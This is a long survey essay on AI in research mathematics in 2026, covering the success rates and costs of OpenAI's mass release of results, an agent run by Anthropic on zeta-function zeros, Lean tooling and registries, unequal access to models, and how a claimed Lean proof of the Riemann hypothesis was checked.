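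Opinions differ on how important the results are. Leech and colleagues count among them 90 of the 500 open problems that an AI system ranked as most important, and they consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that for a human, one of the proofs would mean "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). Calegari's *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* (2026) calls the release a watershed in the history of mathematics, but says it made very little progress on the general problems of the Langlands programme, a network of conjectures that connects number theory with the study of symmetry.

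### The success rate

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of 9.3 per cent, but OpenAI describes many of the results as partial. Leech and colleagues count that it claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems (about 234) and solutions in special cases to another 27 per cent (about 100). The remaining tenth are other kinds of result. If only full solutions count as successes, the rate is about 5.9 per cent.

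| What counts as a success | Number of problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |

The last row relies on the 42 per cent of problems for which Leech and colleagues found a complete Lean proof, and it may include some partial results. All four rates are approximate because 4,000 is a round number. If OpenAI had posed 3,500 problems, the rate for full solutions would be 6.7 per cent, and with 4,500 it would be 5.2 per cent. The zeta function theorem, and perhaps others, also came from extra effort. Even if each of the three withdrawals removed a full solution, the rate would drop only from 5.9 to 5.8 per cent.

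These rates are higher than those of Google DeepMind's two teams (0.6 and 2.5 per cent) and GPT-6 Astra (2.9 per cent) on Erdős problems. But the problems differed in difficulty, so none of these figures is a fair measure of progress. Leech and colleagues recall that OpenAI earlier announced a rate of 45 per cent. Anyone can raise a success rate by choosing easier problems, so a rate is hard to interpret without the list of problems.

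The only public estimate of how many problems OpenAI tried for its August results is a rumour. On 2 September the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a claim that the team had tried about 500 problems to get ten solutions, a rate of 2 per cent.

### The cost of a solved problem

OpenAI reported the computing behind its October results in hours of ChatGPT Pro, not dollars. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert three hours into 1 to 20 million tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and put the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. This leaves out the cost of OpenAI's failed attempts, of which there were about 3,600.

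The table below gives the cost per success under three assumptions about the failures. Failures would be cheap if a model gave up early on hopeless problems, and expensive if it kept trying until its allowance ran out.

| Assumption about failed attempts | Cost per published result | Cost per full solution |
|---|---|---|
| They cost nothing | $100–$1,000 | $160–$1,600 |
| Each cost as much as a success | $1,100–$10,800 | $1,700–$17,100 |
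| Each cost three times as much as a success | $3,000–$30,300 | $4,800–$48,100 |

The middle row is the most natural starting point, and it gives a cost of between $1,700 and $17,100 for a full solution. These figures cover only the computing used in the search. They exclude training the model, the salaries of OpenAI's staff, formalising the proofs, and the extra computing for the zeta function theorem.

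Earlier results are consistent with this range. According to OpenAI's August announcement, each of those ten solutions cost about $200, not the $2,000 that Willison understood. If the rumour of 500 attempts is true and each attempt cost $200, the company spent $100,000, or $10,000 for each problem it solved. Adamczewski and Bloom also arrived at about $10,000 for a hard Erdős problem, counting failures. So a company may spend perhaps fifty times the advertised cost of a solution to get one.

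### Lean proofs, corrections and what OpenAI held back

On 10 October, Leech and colleagues counted 42 per cent of the release as checked by a proof assistant. In November the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, put the share at about 45 per cent. The share may have grown, since OpenAI had said it would add formalisations as it obtained them, but the first figure is a share of problems and the second a share of papers. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original conjectures. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people have to decide whether it proves the right statement.

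Besides the three withdrawn manuscripts, 14 others needed repairs by 10 October, which makes 17 of 722, or 2.4 per cent. Leech and colleagues consider this rate normal for work at the frontier of mathematics. But people found these errors in the first four days, when few manuscripts can have had a careful reader, so the final number is likely to be higher.

The day after the release, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure, the model's design or the failure rate. He could not tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go or revised it after Lean found errors. This matters to him because a system that depends on constant checking by Lean might be useless in fields without such a checker. He was partly wrong about the failure rate, since OpenAI did publish the number of problems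 it attempted. His other complaints are better supported. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results, and outsiders could not run the model.

Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems, published both the problems and the code for its Erdős benchmark so that other people can repeat the test. A company can publish correct proofs while keeping its methods private, but then outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from the model, the choice of problems or the number of attempts.

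### How the two ways of working compare

A mathematician can spend years on a problem without solving it, and so prefers one that looks within reach and should teach something even if the attempt fails. A company that can make 4,000 attempts has much less reason to be selective. It can try problems that specialists think are hopeless or not worth a year of work, and see which ones it solves. Readers must then decide which of the 372 results deserve their time.

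Some mathematicians resent having this choice made for them. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release in a statement, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replied by imagining G. H. Hardy saying this to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who had sent him strange new formulas. Aaronson is right that nobody has ever needed permission to prove a theorem. But Ramanujan sent a few pages rather than 722 manuscripts, and Hardy could read them and invite him to work together.

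Speed is the most obvious difference. Green and Tao were stuck on the Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture for most of two decades, while the model needed the equivalent of three hours for an average result. If the failures took equally long, all 4,000 attempts came to 12,000 hours, or 500 days of continuous running, and a company can shorten that by running many attempts at once. Reading is much harder to speed up. If a specialist needed a month to check and absorb each manuscript, the whole release would take one person sixty years. Mathematicians who find a proof themselves do much of this work along the way, because they have to understand the steps to find them.

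The costs are harder to compare. Suppose a researcher costs a university $150,000 a year, spends half their time on research and completes two papers a year. Each paper then costs $37,500, more than twice the upper end of the middle estimate for a full solution by OpenAI's model. The gap is probably wider, because most papers do not settle a known open problem. But the salary also pays for someone who can teach the subject, referee other people's papers and use what they learned on the next problem.

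Mathematicians seldom publish their failures, so their record is not obviously better than OpenAI's. But they remember what went wrong and tell their colleagues and students, and sometimes a failed attempt is useful later. Kempe's mistaken proof of the four-colour theorem gave Appel and Haken their strategy a century later. From OpenAI's count of attempts, readers can learn how many problems its model failed to solve, but not where each attempt went wrong. Particle physicists handle this better. When a search at ATLAS finds no new particle, the team publishes the result because it rules out places where one might have been.

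An ordinary paper names people who take responsibility for its claims and can explain them. A paper written by a model can appear without anyone having understood its argument. The person who wrote the prompt may know little about the field, and readers who find a gap have to raise it with the company. Calegari says the manuscripts also broke the profession's rules for crediting earlier work.

The write-up suffers for a similar reason. Calegari finds "tremendous ideas" in the papers but considers them "atrociously written". McBurnett reports that Tao has called AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivialities and hurry past the interesting parts. The referees in First Proof noticed the same problem in June. Someone who has struggled with a problem usually knows which step was hard and can warn the reader. OpenAI has promised better citations and exposition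 in future releases, and says it will fund workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI.

Mathematicians also come away from a proof with new techniques and a better sense of what to try next. A language model does not normally change when it solves a problem, unless its developer trains it again on the result. Its papers do accumulate, however, and later agents can read them. Four other papers in the release already cite the zeta function theorem. Aaronson has no doubt that specialists who understood the new ideas in all 372 results would use them to do many new things, some of practical value. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, but allows that someone might be happy to leave the understanding to machines as well.

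Mathematicians can also use AI in the older way of working, where one person chooses a problem and concentrates on it. Alpöge did this when he proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and he can say what he learned from it. But he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The two ways of working can therefore overlap.

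### Is "industrial" the right word?

Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, has long objected to thinking of mathematics as a kind of production. In a 2019 essay on Fermat's Last Theorem for Quanta Magazine, he argued that Wiles's proof was valuable because it started an open-ended conversation in which other mathematicians reworked and extended its ideas. He objected to treating the proof as a self-contained object that a machine could certify once and for all. Since 2021 he has written *Silicon Reckoner*, a newsletter about the mechanisation of mathematics and whose interests it serves.

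On this view, industrial language leads people to value the wrong thing. A factory can count its output because one unit is much like another, but theorems differ too much for that. A success rate of 9.3 per cent counts the zeta function theorem and a special case of a minor question equally. Industrial language can also make a company's way of organising the work seem inevitable, as though mathematics had reached the stage that manufacturing reached in the nineteenth century. Other industrial comparisons are openly hostile. The day before Tao's interview, Numberphile released a podcast with the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin called "The Strip Mining of Mathematical Proofs".

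Tao's position is closer to Harris's than their shared vocabulary suggests. He uses "industrial" to describe the scale of the work, without implying that more theorems are always better, and in his Caltech lecture he criticised the emphasis on solving problems automatically. Mathematicians divided up large tasks long before AI. About a hundred of them classified the finite simple groups, and few people thought this made the result less mathematical, though they worked in the ordinary way, with every author understanding their own part.

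Calegari replies to the fear that AI will hollow out the subject. He writes that even if the release had solved every problem in the Langlands programme, thinking it had "solved number theory" would be as naive as thinking that the periodic table solved chemistry. This answers people who think a company could exhaust mathematics, but it does little to answer Harris, who would agree that there is always more mathematics to do but asks whether people will still be having the conversation.

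By 10 October, four days after OpenAI published the zeta function theorem, Leech and colleagues had found a follow-up paper to it. This suggests that a theorem proved by a machine can start the kind of conversation Harris cares about, at least when it is important enough for specialists to read immediately. Because 372 results arrived on one day, most of the others had to wait to be read.

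## How do mathematicians work with AI agents and build tools for them?

Few mathematicians use AI on the scale of OpenAI's October release. Most ask one model at a time for help with their own projects. A smaller number direct teams of agents or write the software that runs them, and others build libraries and registries that people and agents share.

### From search engine to team of agents

Mathematicians often use AI to learn techniques from areas they do not know. A journalist who spoke with more than 20 mathematicians at the 2026 International Congress heard about this use more than any other, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, once had to read a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help, but an AI system now points him to the results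 he needs. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University said that colleagues feel less threatened by a powerful search engine than by a system that proves theorems.

Besides using AI to search, Tao has it write code, draw figures, run calculations and test whether an approach is worth pursuing, according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026). In September 2024 he compared working with an OpenAI model to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". By March 2026 he thought that AI "saves more time than it wastes" in mathematics and theoretical physics. He now loses so little when a test fails that he tries "crazier things".

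Neckrasov also has AI fill gaps in arguments he has planned. He pays $200 a month for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before he asks it to prove anything, he decides what the project is about and which methods should work, then tells Codex which papers to read and which approach to follow. Codex supplies the details and reviews his drafts. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez used ChatGPT for one part of a larger project. He needed a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules) with special properties, and ChatGPT constructed one that he thought would have been very difficult to find even with a computer program.

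Abhishek Saha, of Queen Mary University of London, gives models whole stretches of routine work. In one day with GPT-5.5 Pro, he did what would previously have taken him weeks, and he felt more like a conductor than someone "doubling up as the whole orchestra", according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. He thinks the best models are at least as good in his area as a solid PhD student who never tires. This is one person's impression, but it is close to the view Tao has come to.

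Some mathematicians direct several agents at once. In December 2026, Carlo Pagano guided a team of agents running on an internal version of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4. The agents proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). The conjecture is a set of predictions from the 1980s about class groups, which measure how badly unique factorisation fails in a number system.

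Levent Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis more as a collaborator than as a manager. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's letter about the work. Alpöge had seen two quite different ideas succeed together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation for the whole numbers. The model for the proof was Sergei Stepanov's proof of a version of the hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials. Stepanov's proof relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers.

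Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Claude proposed that a sum over the primes up to X needed √X lifts, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". In his letter, Alpöge dates an OpenAI result to 6 October and a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis to 16 November, 41 days later.

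People who write a scaffold decide in advance how many agents will attempt a problem, what each agent can see and when to stop. The Zurich-based team behind ProofCouncil did this for First Proof. A scaffold can also combine different kinds of programs. In April 2026 mathematicians at Carnegie Mellon solved an open problem in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. They used code written by language models, formal proof, and SAT solvers, which are programs that check whether a long list of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once.

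### One run, step by step

An agent workflow usually has seven steps, though teams often repeat or reorder them. Someone states the problem, splits it into parts, runs several attempts in parallel and has other agents criticise the results. The team then formalises the argument, checks that it is new and that it proves the intended result, and rewrites it for readers.

Anthropic published unusually full records of one such run, which in August 2026 raised the proven minimum share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros on the centre line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called this the first major AI advance on the distribution of prime numbers. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November made the bound obsolete, but the records still show who did what.

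| Step | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| State the problem | Wrote a precise target for each agent | Jarred Sumner asked for an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, and later for a bound of two thirds |
| Split it | Proposed sub-goals and directions | Sumner asked for a list of steps and suggested three starting ideas, which all failed |
| Run attempts in parallel | Launched 60 sub-agents, of which 58 ran | Sumner interrupted two and repeatedly asked for more |
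| Criticise | Ran 13 referees and other checkers | Nothing |
| Formalise | Wrote a Lean proof | Eric Easley worked with Claude |
| Check | Searched the literature and asked for a human reader | Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman studied the proof, and two outside experts examined the paper |
| Rewrite for readers | Drafted and revised the paper | Alpöge and Furman wrote a shorter note for experts |

Sumner, who works at Anthropic and is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude tried 650 ideas in its first session and that none worked. Sumner then told it to try again. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from the logs without human editing, covers this second session.

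One copy of Claude coordinated the work. It did almost no mathematics itself and wrote briefs for the sub-agents, which were separate copies of the model. Each sub-agent could see only its brief and the files listed in it. Most briefs included the coordinator's forecast of the result and required a control, usually a function that resembles the zeta function but for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false. An argument that would also prove the hypothesis for the control must contain a mistake.

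The coordinator started thirteen approaches in the first half hour, and none succeeded. Sumner thought it was a good sign that they had all hit the same obstacle, but the coordinator told him it had only rediscovered what experts already knew. When he asked what steps would bring a proof closer, it listed six, from a tool for testing ideas up to the hypothesis itself, and he replied "Let's do all rungs now." One of the sub-agents then reported that a mathematical object it had planned to use had negative parts where the hypothesis would need it to have none. The coordinator did not act on this report for twelve hours.

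On the evening of 3 August Sumner asked for more ideas. The coordinator went back to the negative parts and wrote a brief for a sub-agent called E2. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is an annotated transcript of E2's work, which lasted 3 hours and 34 minutes. The transcript leaves out the model's private reasoning, including its reasoning during a 32-minute gap before E2 wrote down its first result.

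E2 worked with the Weil form, a formula that assigns a number to each function in a certain family and can be computed from either the primes or the zeros. Each distinct zero on the centre line adds one independent direction in which the form is positive. Each symmetrical pair of zeros off the line adds one positive direction and one negative direction. E2's brief was to count the negative directions, which would limit the number of pairs off the line. E2 found no negative directions in any range it could compute, so the count was useless.

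E2 counted positive directions instead. Suppose a stretch of the strip contains 100 zeros, and the primes imply that the form has at least 75 positive directions there. If 50 zeros lie on the line and the other 50 form 25 pairs, there are at most 50 + 25 = 75 positive directions. If only 40 were on the line, there would be 30 pairs and at most 70 positive directions, which is too few. At least half the zeros must therefore lie on the line. The coordinator had supplied the object and the goal, but E2 found the argument by abandoning the method it had been given.

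The coordinator told Sumner "my prior is that it's wrong" and launched three referees within ten minutes. It gave each a different part of the argument to attack and did not let them read one another's reports. One referee tried to fool the method with hundreds of invented zeros off the line, and failed. It also found a false premise in E2's write-up and proposed a repair, which a fourth referee later made rigorous. Another sub-agent re-proved a central step without seeing E2's version. A literature search found that four mathematicians had already published the main fact about primes that the proof needed.

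Sumner then typed "Push it to 2/3", a request the coordinator had guessed three minutes earlier. The coordinator assigned one sub-agent to improve the choice of functions, which raised the bound only from 50 to 50.66 per cent. It assigned a second sub-agent to make pairs off the line count for less. The method recommended in the second sub-agent's brief did not work, but after about three hours the sub-agent saved a new inequality with a five-line proof. Four minutes later a technical fault stopped it mid-sentence. The coordinator found the file, checked the proof and restarted the sub-agent, which completed the argument for two thirds. The improved choice of functions then raised the bound to 67.2 per cent.

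The referees found a real gap, but they were copies of the same model and could miss the same errors. One reported at least 99 per cent confidence in the new inequality but only about 40 per cent in the whole result. The coordinator recommended that a person read the paper next. Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, experts on the zeta function, examined it, and the Lean proof passed an automatic check. The paper, Claude (2026), names Alpöge and Furman as responsible for communicating the result.

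Anthropic describes Sumner's messages as mostly encouragement. The logs show that he also set the target of two thirds and kept the search going after most of it had failed. Neither required knowledge of number theory. A researcher at Anthropic did something similar when Claude Mythos Preview looked for weaknesses in encryption methods. In prompts quoted by Willison (2026), the researcher wrote that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", and repeatedly refused to let the model choose an easier target. Barreto and Price had dealt with the same problem in January by making Erdős problems seem easier. Later models may need less of this kind of prompting.

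Mathematicians seldom publish a complete record of how they used AI. Asaf Hadari and Thomas Koberda recall in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) that a journal asked one of them in late September 2026 for a brief opinion on a paper by a prominent author. He suspected AI had generated all of it. The paper disclosed help from AI, but too vaguely for him to tell whether the author had developed the idea or only checked the result.

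In *From Solvers to Research*, Tao and his coauthors ask researchers to document the whole workflow, including the exact statement, the model and its tools, the computing used, every human intervention and the history of review. They point out that someone who can rebuild a Lean proof may still be unable to repeat the process that produced it. Outsiders can rebuild Anthropic's proof but cannot repeat the run, because it used an unreleased model.

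### Building the tools

Tao argues that mathematicians need new workflows and infrastructure to work with AI on their own terms. Much of this infrastructure consists of formal mathematics. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains definitions and theorems that later proofs can reuse. If Mathlib lacks a definition that an agent needs, the agent has to write its own, and a slightly wrong definition can make a proof worthless even though Lean accepts every step. Library builders therefore spend much of their time choosing definitions that will suit many later theorems.

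*The integrated explicit analytic number theory network* (Tao, 2026) proposes formalising a web of explicit estimates in number theory. An explicit estimate gives a bound with actual numbers, such as a limit on how far the count of primes can differ from its predicted value. Researchers use one paper's estimates in the next, so a numerical error can carry over into papers that never mention its source.

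One example concerns highly abundant numbers, whose divisors add up to more than those of any smaller number. The number 12 is highly abundant, and its divisors add up to 28. It is also the smallest number divisible by 1, 2, 3 and 4. The smallest number divisible by every integer from 1 to n is highly abundant exactly when n is at most 70, or is from 81 to 96, 125 to 148 or 169 to 172. Explicit estimates cover n from 896,932 upwards, and a computer checked the smaller cases. Lean has verified the whole theorem, assuming a 2018 estimate by Pierre Dusart, so readers can see exactly which outside result it depends on.

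Lists of problems are also tools. For Bloom's Erdős site and First Proof, experts had to state questions precisely and find out whether anyone had already answered them. Lean also has a public benchmark for formalisation. Anyone can propose a hard theorem, preferably one with a published proof, and reviewers decide whether to include it. A program called Comparator checks the solutions, and a leaderboard records who submitted them.

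In August 2026, Tao announced a registry called Palomar in a post of the same name on his blog, What's new. According to Lean's timeline, Kim Morrison launched the registry. A growing number of people were posting AI-generated Lean proofs, and readers who did not know Lean had trouble telling what the files established. Someone has to confirm that Lean accepts the proof, that the proof adds no extra assumptions, and that the formal statement means what its author claims.

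Palomar's submission template puts the statement alone in a short file that a person can read, and keeps the proof elsewhere. Comparator can then check that the proof matches the statement. This helps most with very long proofs. Nobody can read all of Alpöge's proof, but a number theorist who knows some Lean can read the definition of the Riemann hypothesis.

Lean and its libraries change, so a proof that runs today may fail next year unless someone updates it. Lean Pool, an archive that AI maintains, updates completed projects by people or machines, which a registry does not do. It also adds search and documentation. Its projects are mostly independent of one another, whereas Mathlib is a single connected library. An agent can search the archive for a finished theorem, but two projects may define the same object in incompatible ways.

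Hadari and Koberda propose building agents as a kind of mathematical research. They would create communities of artificial mathematicians with different abilities, concepts and standards, and compare the mathematics that each community develops. If very different communities all invented groups or prime numbers, this would suggest that the concepts do not depend on human habits. The evidence would be weak if all the agents had learned from human textbooks, so designers would have to control what the agents read.

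### Do better models still need scaffolds?

First Proof offers the clearest comparison because it tested scaffolds and a model alone on the same problems. In both June and October, the best scaffold solved two more problems than OpenAI's model alone. A gap of two problems out of ten could be luck, and comparing the best of several scaffolds with a single model favors the scaffolds. October's model also solved as many problems as June's best scaffold, though the problems were different. On this thin evidence, a good scaffold improved results about as much as four months of progress in the models.

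OpenAI's results suggest that scaffolds matter less. In May, its model disproved the unit distance conjecture without the elaborate software that earlier systems had used. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, an essay from that month, treats this as the main technical news, but it also includes a prediction that the future lies in smaller, cheaper models with stronger scaffolds, because the largest models cost so much to run. OpenAI also used single agents for most of its October results. It did not publish a comparison with a scaffold on the same problems, so nobody outside the company knows how many of its failures a scaffold could have prevented.

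The two sessions of the zeta run suggest a third possibility, that a capable model can take over much of the organising that engineers used to write into software. The first session used a fixed pipeline of about a thousand short-lived agents, which collected ideas and tried to refute them. None of its output went into the proof. In the second session, Claude used Anthropic's ordinary coding tool and decided for itself which agents to launch, what to tell them and when to ask for referees. Its sixty agents worked for longer and in much more depth. This is only one case, and Claude also had a list of failed ideas to avoid the second time.

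Other parts of a scaffold remain necessary. Lean rejects false steps however capable the model is, and independent referees are useful because they have not seen the reasoning that produced the proof. Long projects also need saved files. The sub-agent that found the decisive inequality saved its proof to disk four minutes before the technical fault, which would otherwise have erased it. Better models will probably make elaborate prompts and fixed divisions of labour less useful, but checkers and records should become more important as proofs get longer.

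### Skills that gain and lose value

In March 2026, Tao expected that the scarce skills would become choosing the right problem, designing the workflow and checking the result. Routine calculation, coding and literature search were already losing value, because he had handed them to AI himself. Skill at finding a proof for a clearly stated problem has lost value since then. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem that Gowers had spent considerable time on.

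Writing Lean by hand has also become less valuable. *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a first-hand account from the Xena Project blog, describes research that combined language models with formal proof. A friend of its writers who had not looked at Lean for three years found the field completely changed. The writers later thought they had worked in "a very brief window". In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, a task far too large for one person working by hand. People who know Lean can still judge whether a definition is right, and Palomar depends on that knowledge.

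Skill at designing workflows for AI agents may not stay rare for long. In the zeta run, Claude wrote the briefs, assigned the referees and predicted one of Sumner's requests. Sumner contributed persistence, which anyone can learn. Alpöge's contribution to the Riemann proof is harder to replace, because he had to know which simplified setting was worth imitating. A mathematician who chose badly could have run many agents without getting a result.

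Yu Deng, a Fields medallist at the University of Chicago, expects people to invent theories, leave technical details to AI, and keep redefining what counts as technical. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress and has joined OpenAI's safety team, doubts that theory building will remain beyond AI's reach, since people had made similar claims about contest problems and then about research. The evidence so far supports Tsimerman's view on solving stated problems. There is less evidence about inventing theories, because public tests have mostly required proofs.

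Skill in reading proofs has become more valuable. Furman and Alpöge had to work out how Claude's argument related to earlier papers before they could write a short version for experts. Someone who has never struggled with such arguments will find this difficult, even if a model explains each line. Mathematicians may therefore need to keep practising skills that no longer give them an advantage in finding proofs.

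### Who can use the best models

The strongest results have mostly come from models that the public could not use at the time. OpenAI ran an internal model on the first set of First Proof problems, as it explained in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Its model for the unit distance problem and Anthropic's for the zeta function were also unreleased. OpenAI published the ten results from its internal Astra model on 1 August and released GPT-6 Astra in the week of 8 September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). OpenAI's staff could therefore use the model on open problems more than a month before the public could.

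A company may delay releasing a model because it needs time for safety tests or because an early version is too expensive to offer widely. But the delay matters more in mathematics than in most uses of AI, because only one person can be first to prove a theorem. Alpöge works for Anthropic, and Pagano worked with an internal DeepMind model. A specialist with an equally good idea but no connection to a company would have had to try it with a weaker model.

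Cost is a smaller barrier for everyday use. Neckrasov's subscription costs $2,400 a year, less than many conference trips, though still a lot for a graduate student or a department in a poor country. Price solved his Erdős problems with a commercial chatbot, and running OpenAI's model on First Proof's whole October set cost only $36.

Long runs cost far more. Mythos Preview worked for 60 hours on its attacks on encryption, and Willison quotes an estimate of about $100,000 for the computing cost. That would pay for Neckrasov's subscription for more than 40 years. Few pure mathematicians have grants that would cover one such run, let alone the many failures a research group should expect. So AI has made it cheaper to take part in research but more expensive to compete on the hardest problems.

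Mathematicians in China also have limited access to AI tools, according to Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist who heads Qiuzhen College at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He said that a few American companies control the most powerful AI for research and that some of it is closed to Chinese scholars. Yau considers this unfair competition. He would prefer open-source tools that all researchers can use equally, and thinks the Chinese state must act to correct the imbalance. 龙 (2026) reported his remarks in *数学进入了一个新纪元* ("Mathematics has entered a new era"), published in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*.

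Models that anyone can download would solve the problem of access if they were good enough, but the system built on Kimi K3 failed on every problem in First Proof's October round. One test of ten problems is too small to show precisely how far behind it was, but a mathematician who could use only Kimi K3 would have been at a serious disadvantage that month.

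## Can a proof be trusted if no human has read it?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper to explain it. By the next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library had declared it correct. Mathematicians usually take months or years to accept a major proof because somebody has to read it first. This time they relied on programs that check every logical step and on experts who had read one short statement.

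### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime, and near a large number x the share is about 1 in ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, imagines a lottery in which each whole number x is prime with probability 1/ln x. According to the Riemann Hypothesis, the true number of primes up to n differs from the lottery's average by no more than about √n, apart from a factor that grows very slowly. Up to one million, the lottery gives about 78,627 primes on average, and the actual count is 78,498. The difference of 129 is well below 1,000, the square root of a million.

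Bernhard Riemann's own version, from 1859, is that the zeta function's important zeros lie on the centre line of their strip, where the real part is 1/2. For s greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ..., and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. It also equals zero at the negative even numbers, for well-understood reasons. Each zero in the strip adds a ripple to the count of primes, and the ripple grows faster if the zero's real part is larger. A zero to the right of the centre line would therefore make the primes more irregular than the lottery.

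Alpöge and Claude also proved the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe particular kinds of primes, such as those ending in 7. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have published hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Anyone who now drops the "if" depends on Alpöge's proof, so a mistake in it would affect many other results.

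### A proof without a paper

Alpöge announced the result in a four-page note. Maier (2026) remarks in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that such claims appear every year and almost all are wrong. But this one came from a serious number theorist, and anyone with a big enough computer could test it. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the code was probably longer than all the Lean that people have ever written. At five seconds a line, one person would need almost twelve working years to read it.

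In the note, Alpöge said he had left out a written version because it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he did not want to post a "massive unreadable travesty". Three days later he admitted on X that the number was a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the text was about 60,000 pages long. Readers could check the proof but not the page count, and a Chinese newspaper was still repeating the larger figure the day after Alpöge's admission.

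In September, one of Anthropic's models had already formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in a Lean proof almost as long, at 13 million lines. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof follows a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles's argument. Experts had read that argument decades before a computer checked it, so hardly anyone's belief in the theorem depended on the computer. But a computer checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before experts had read it.

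### How Lean checks a proof

People and AI agents seldom write out every logical step of a Lean proof. They use tactics, which are programs that search for the steps between one line and the next. Tactics are complicated and sometimes faulty, but a faulty tactic cannot make a false theorem pass. Tactics produce a proof term, which is a complete record of the steps. Lean's kernel, a small program at the centre of the system, then checks each step against a fixed set of rules. If an AI invents a step, the kernel rejects it, so someone who trusts the kernel does not need to trust Claude or Alpöge.

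Every proof also needs starting assumptions, or axioms. Most of Mathlib needs only three. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that is not empty. The third allows mathematicians to treat related objects as one, as they do when they count 1/2 and 2/4 as the same fraction. Authors can add their own axioms, including one that assumes the theorem itself, and Lean will accept proofs that use them. Careful readers therefore run a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The list also includes the placeholder that programmers put where a proof is missing.

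The kernel itself may contain a bug, so other people have written their own versions, some in different programming languages. A mistake in one is unlikely to recur in all of them. Two recent checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent.

None of these programs can check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), for example, Buzzard writes Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines of Lean, as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The statement looks right and compiles without error, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

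A mistake that makes a formal statement false is usually noticed, because nobody can prove the statement. It is worse if the mistake makes the statement too weak. Suppose a definition of the Riemann hypothesis accidentally covered only zeros that computers had already located. Lean would then accept a proof of a true but useless theorem labelled as the Riemann hypothesis, and only a person who read the definition would notice.

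### The check of the Riemann proof

Buzzard's post, published eight days before Alpöge's announcement, sets out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), issued on 21 November, answers yes to all four and expresses "full confidence" in the proof.

| Question | How people tested it | Result |
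|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory had read it | It is Mathlib's own definition |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it | No errors in 175,187 files |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two programs compared the theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib | Exact match |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers tested the whole record | All accepted it |

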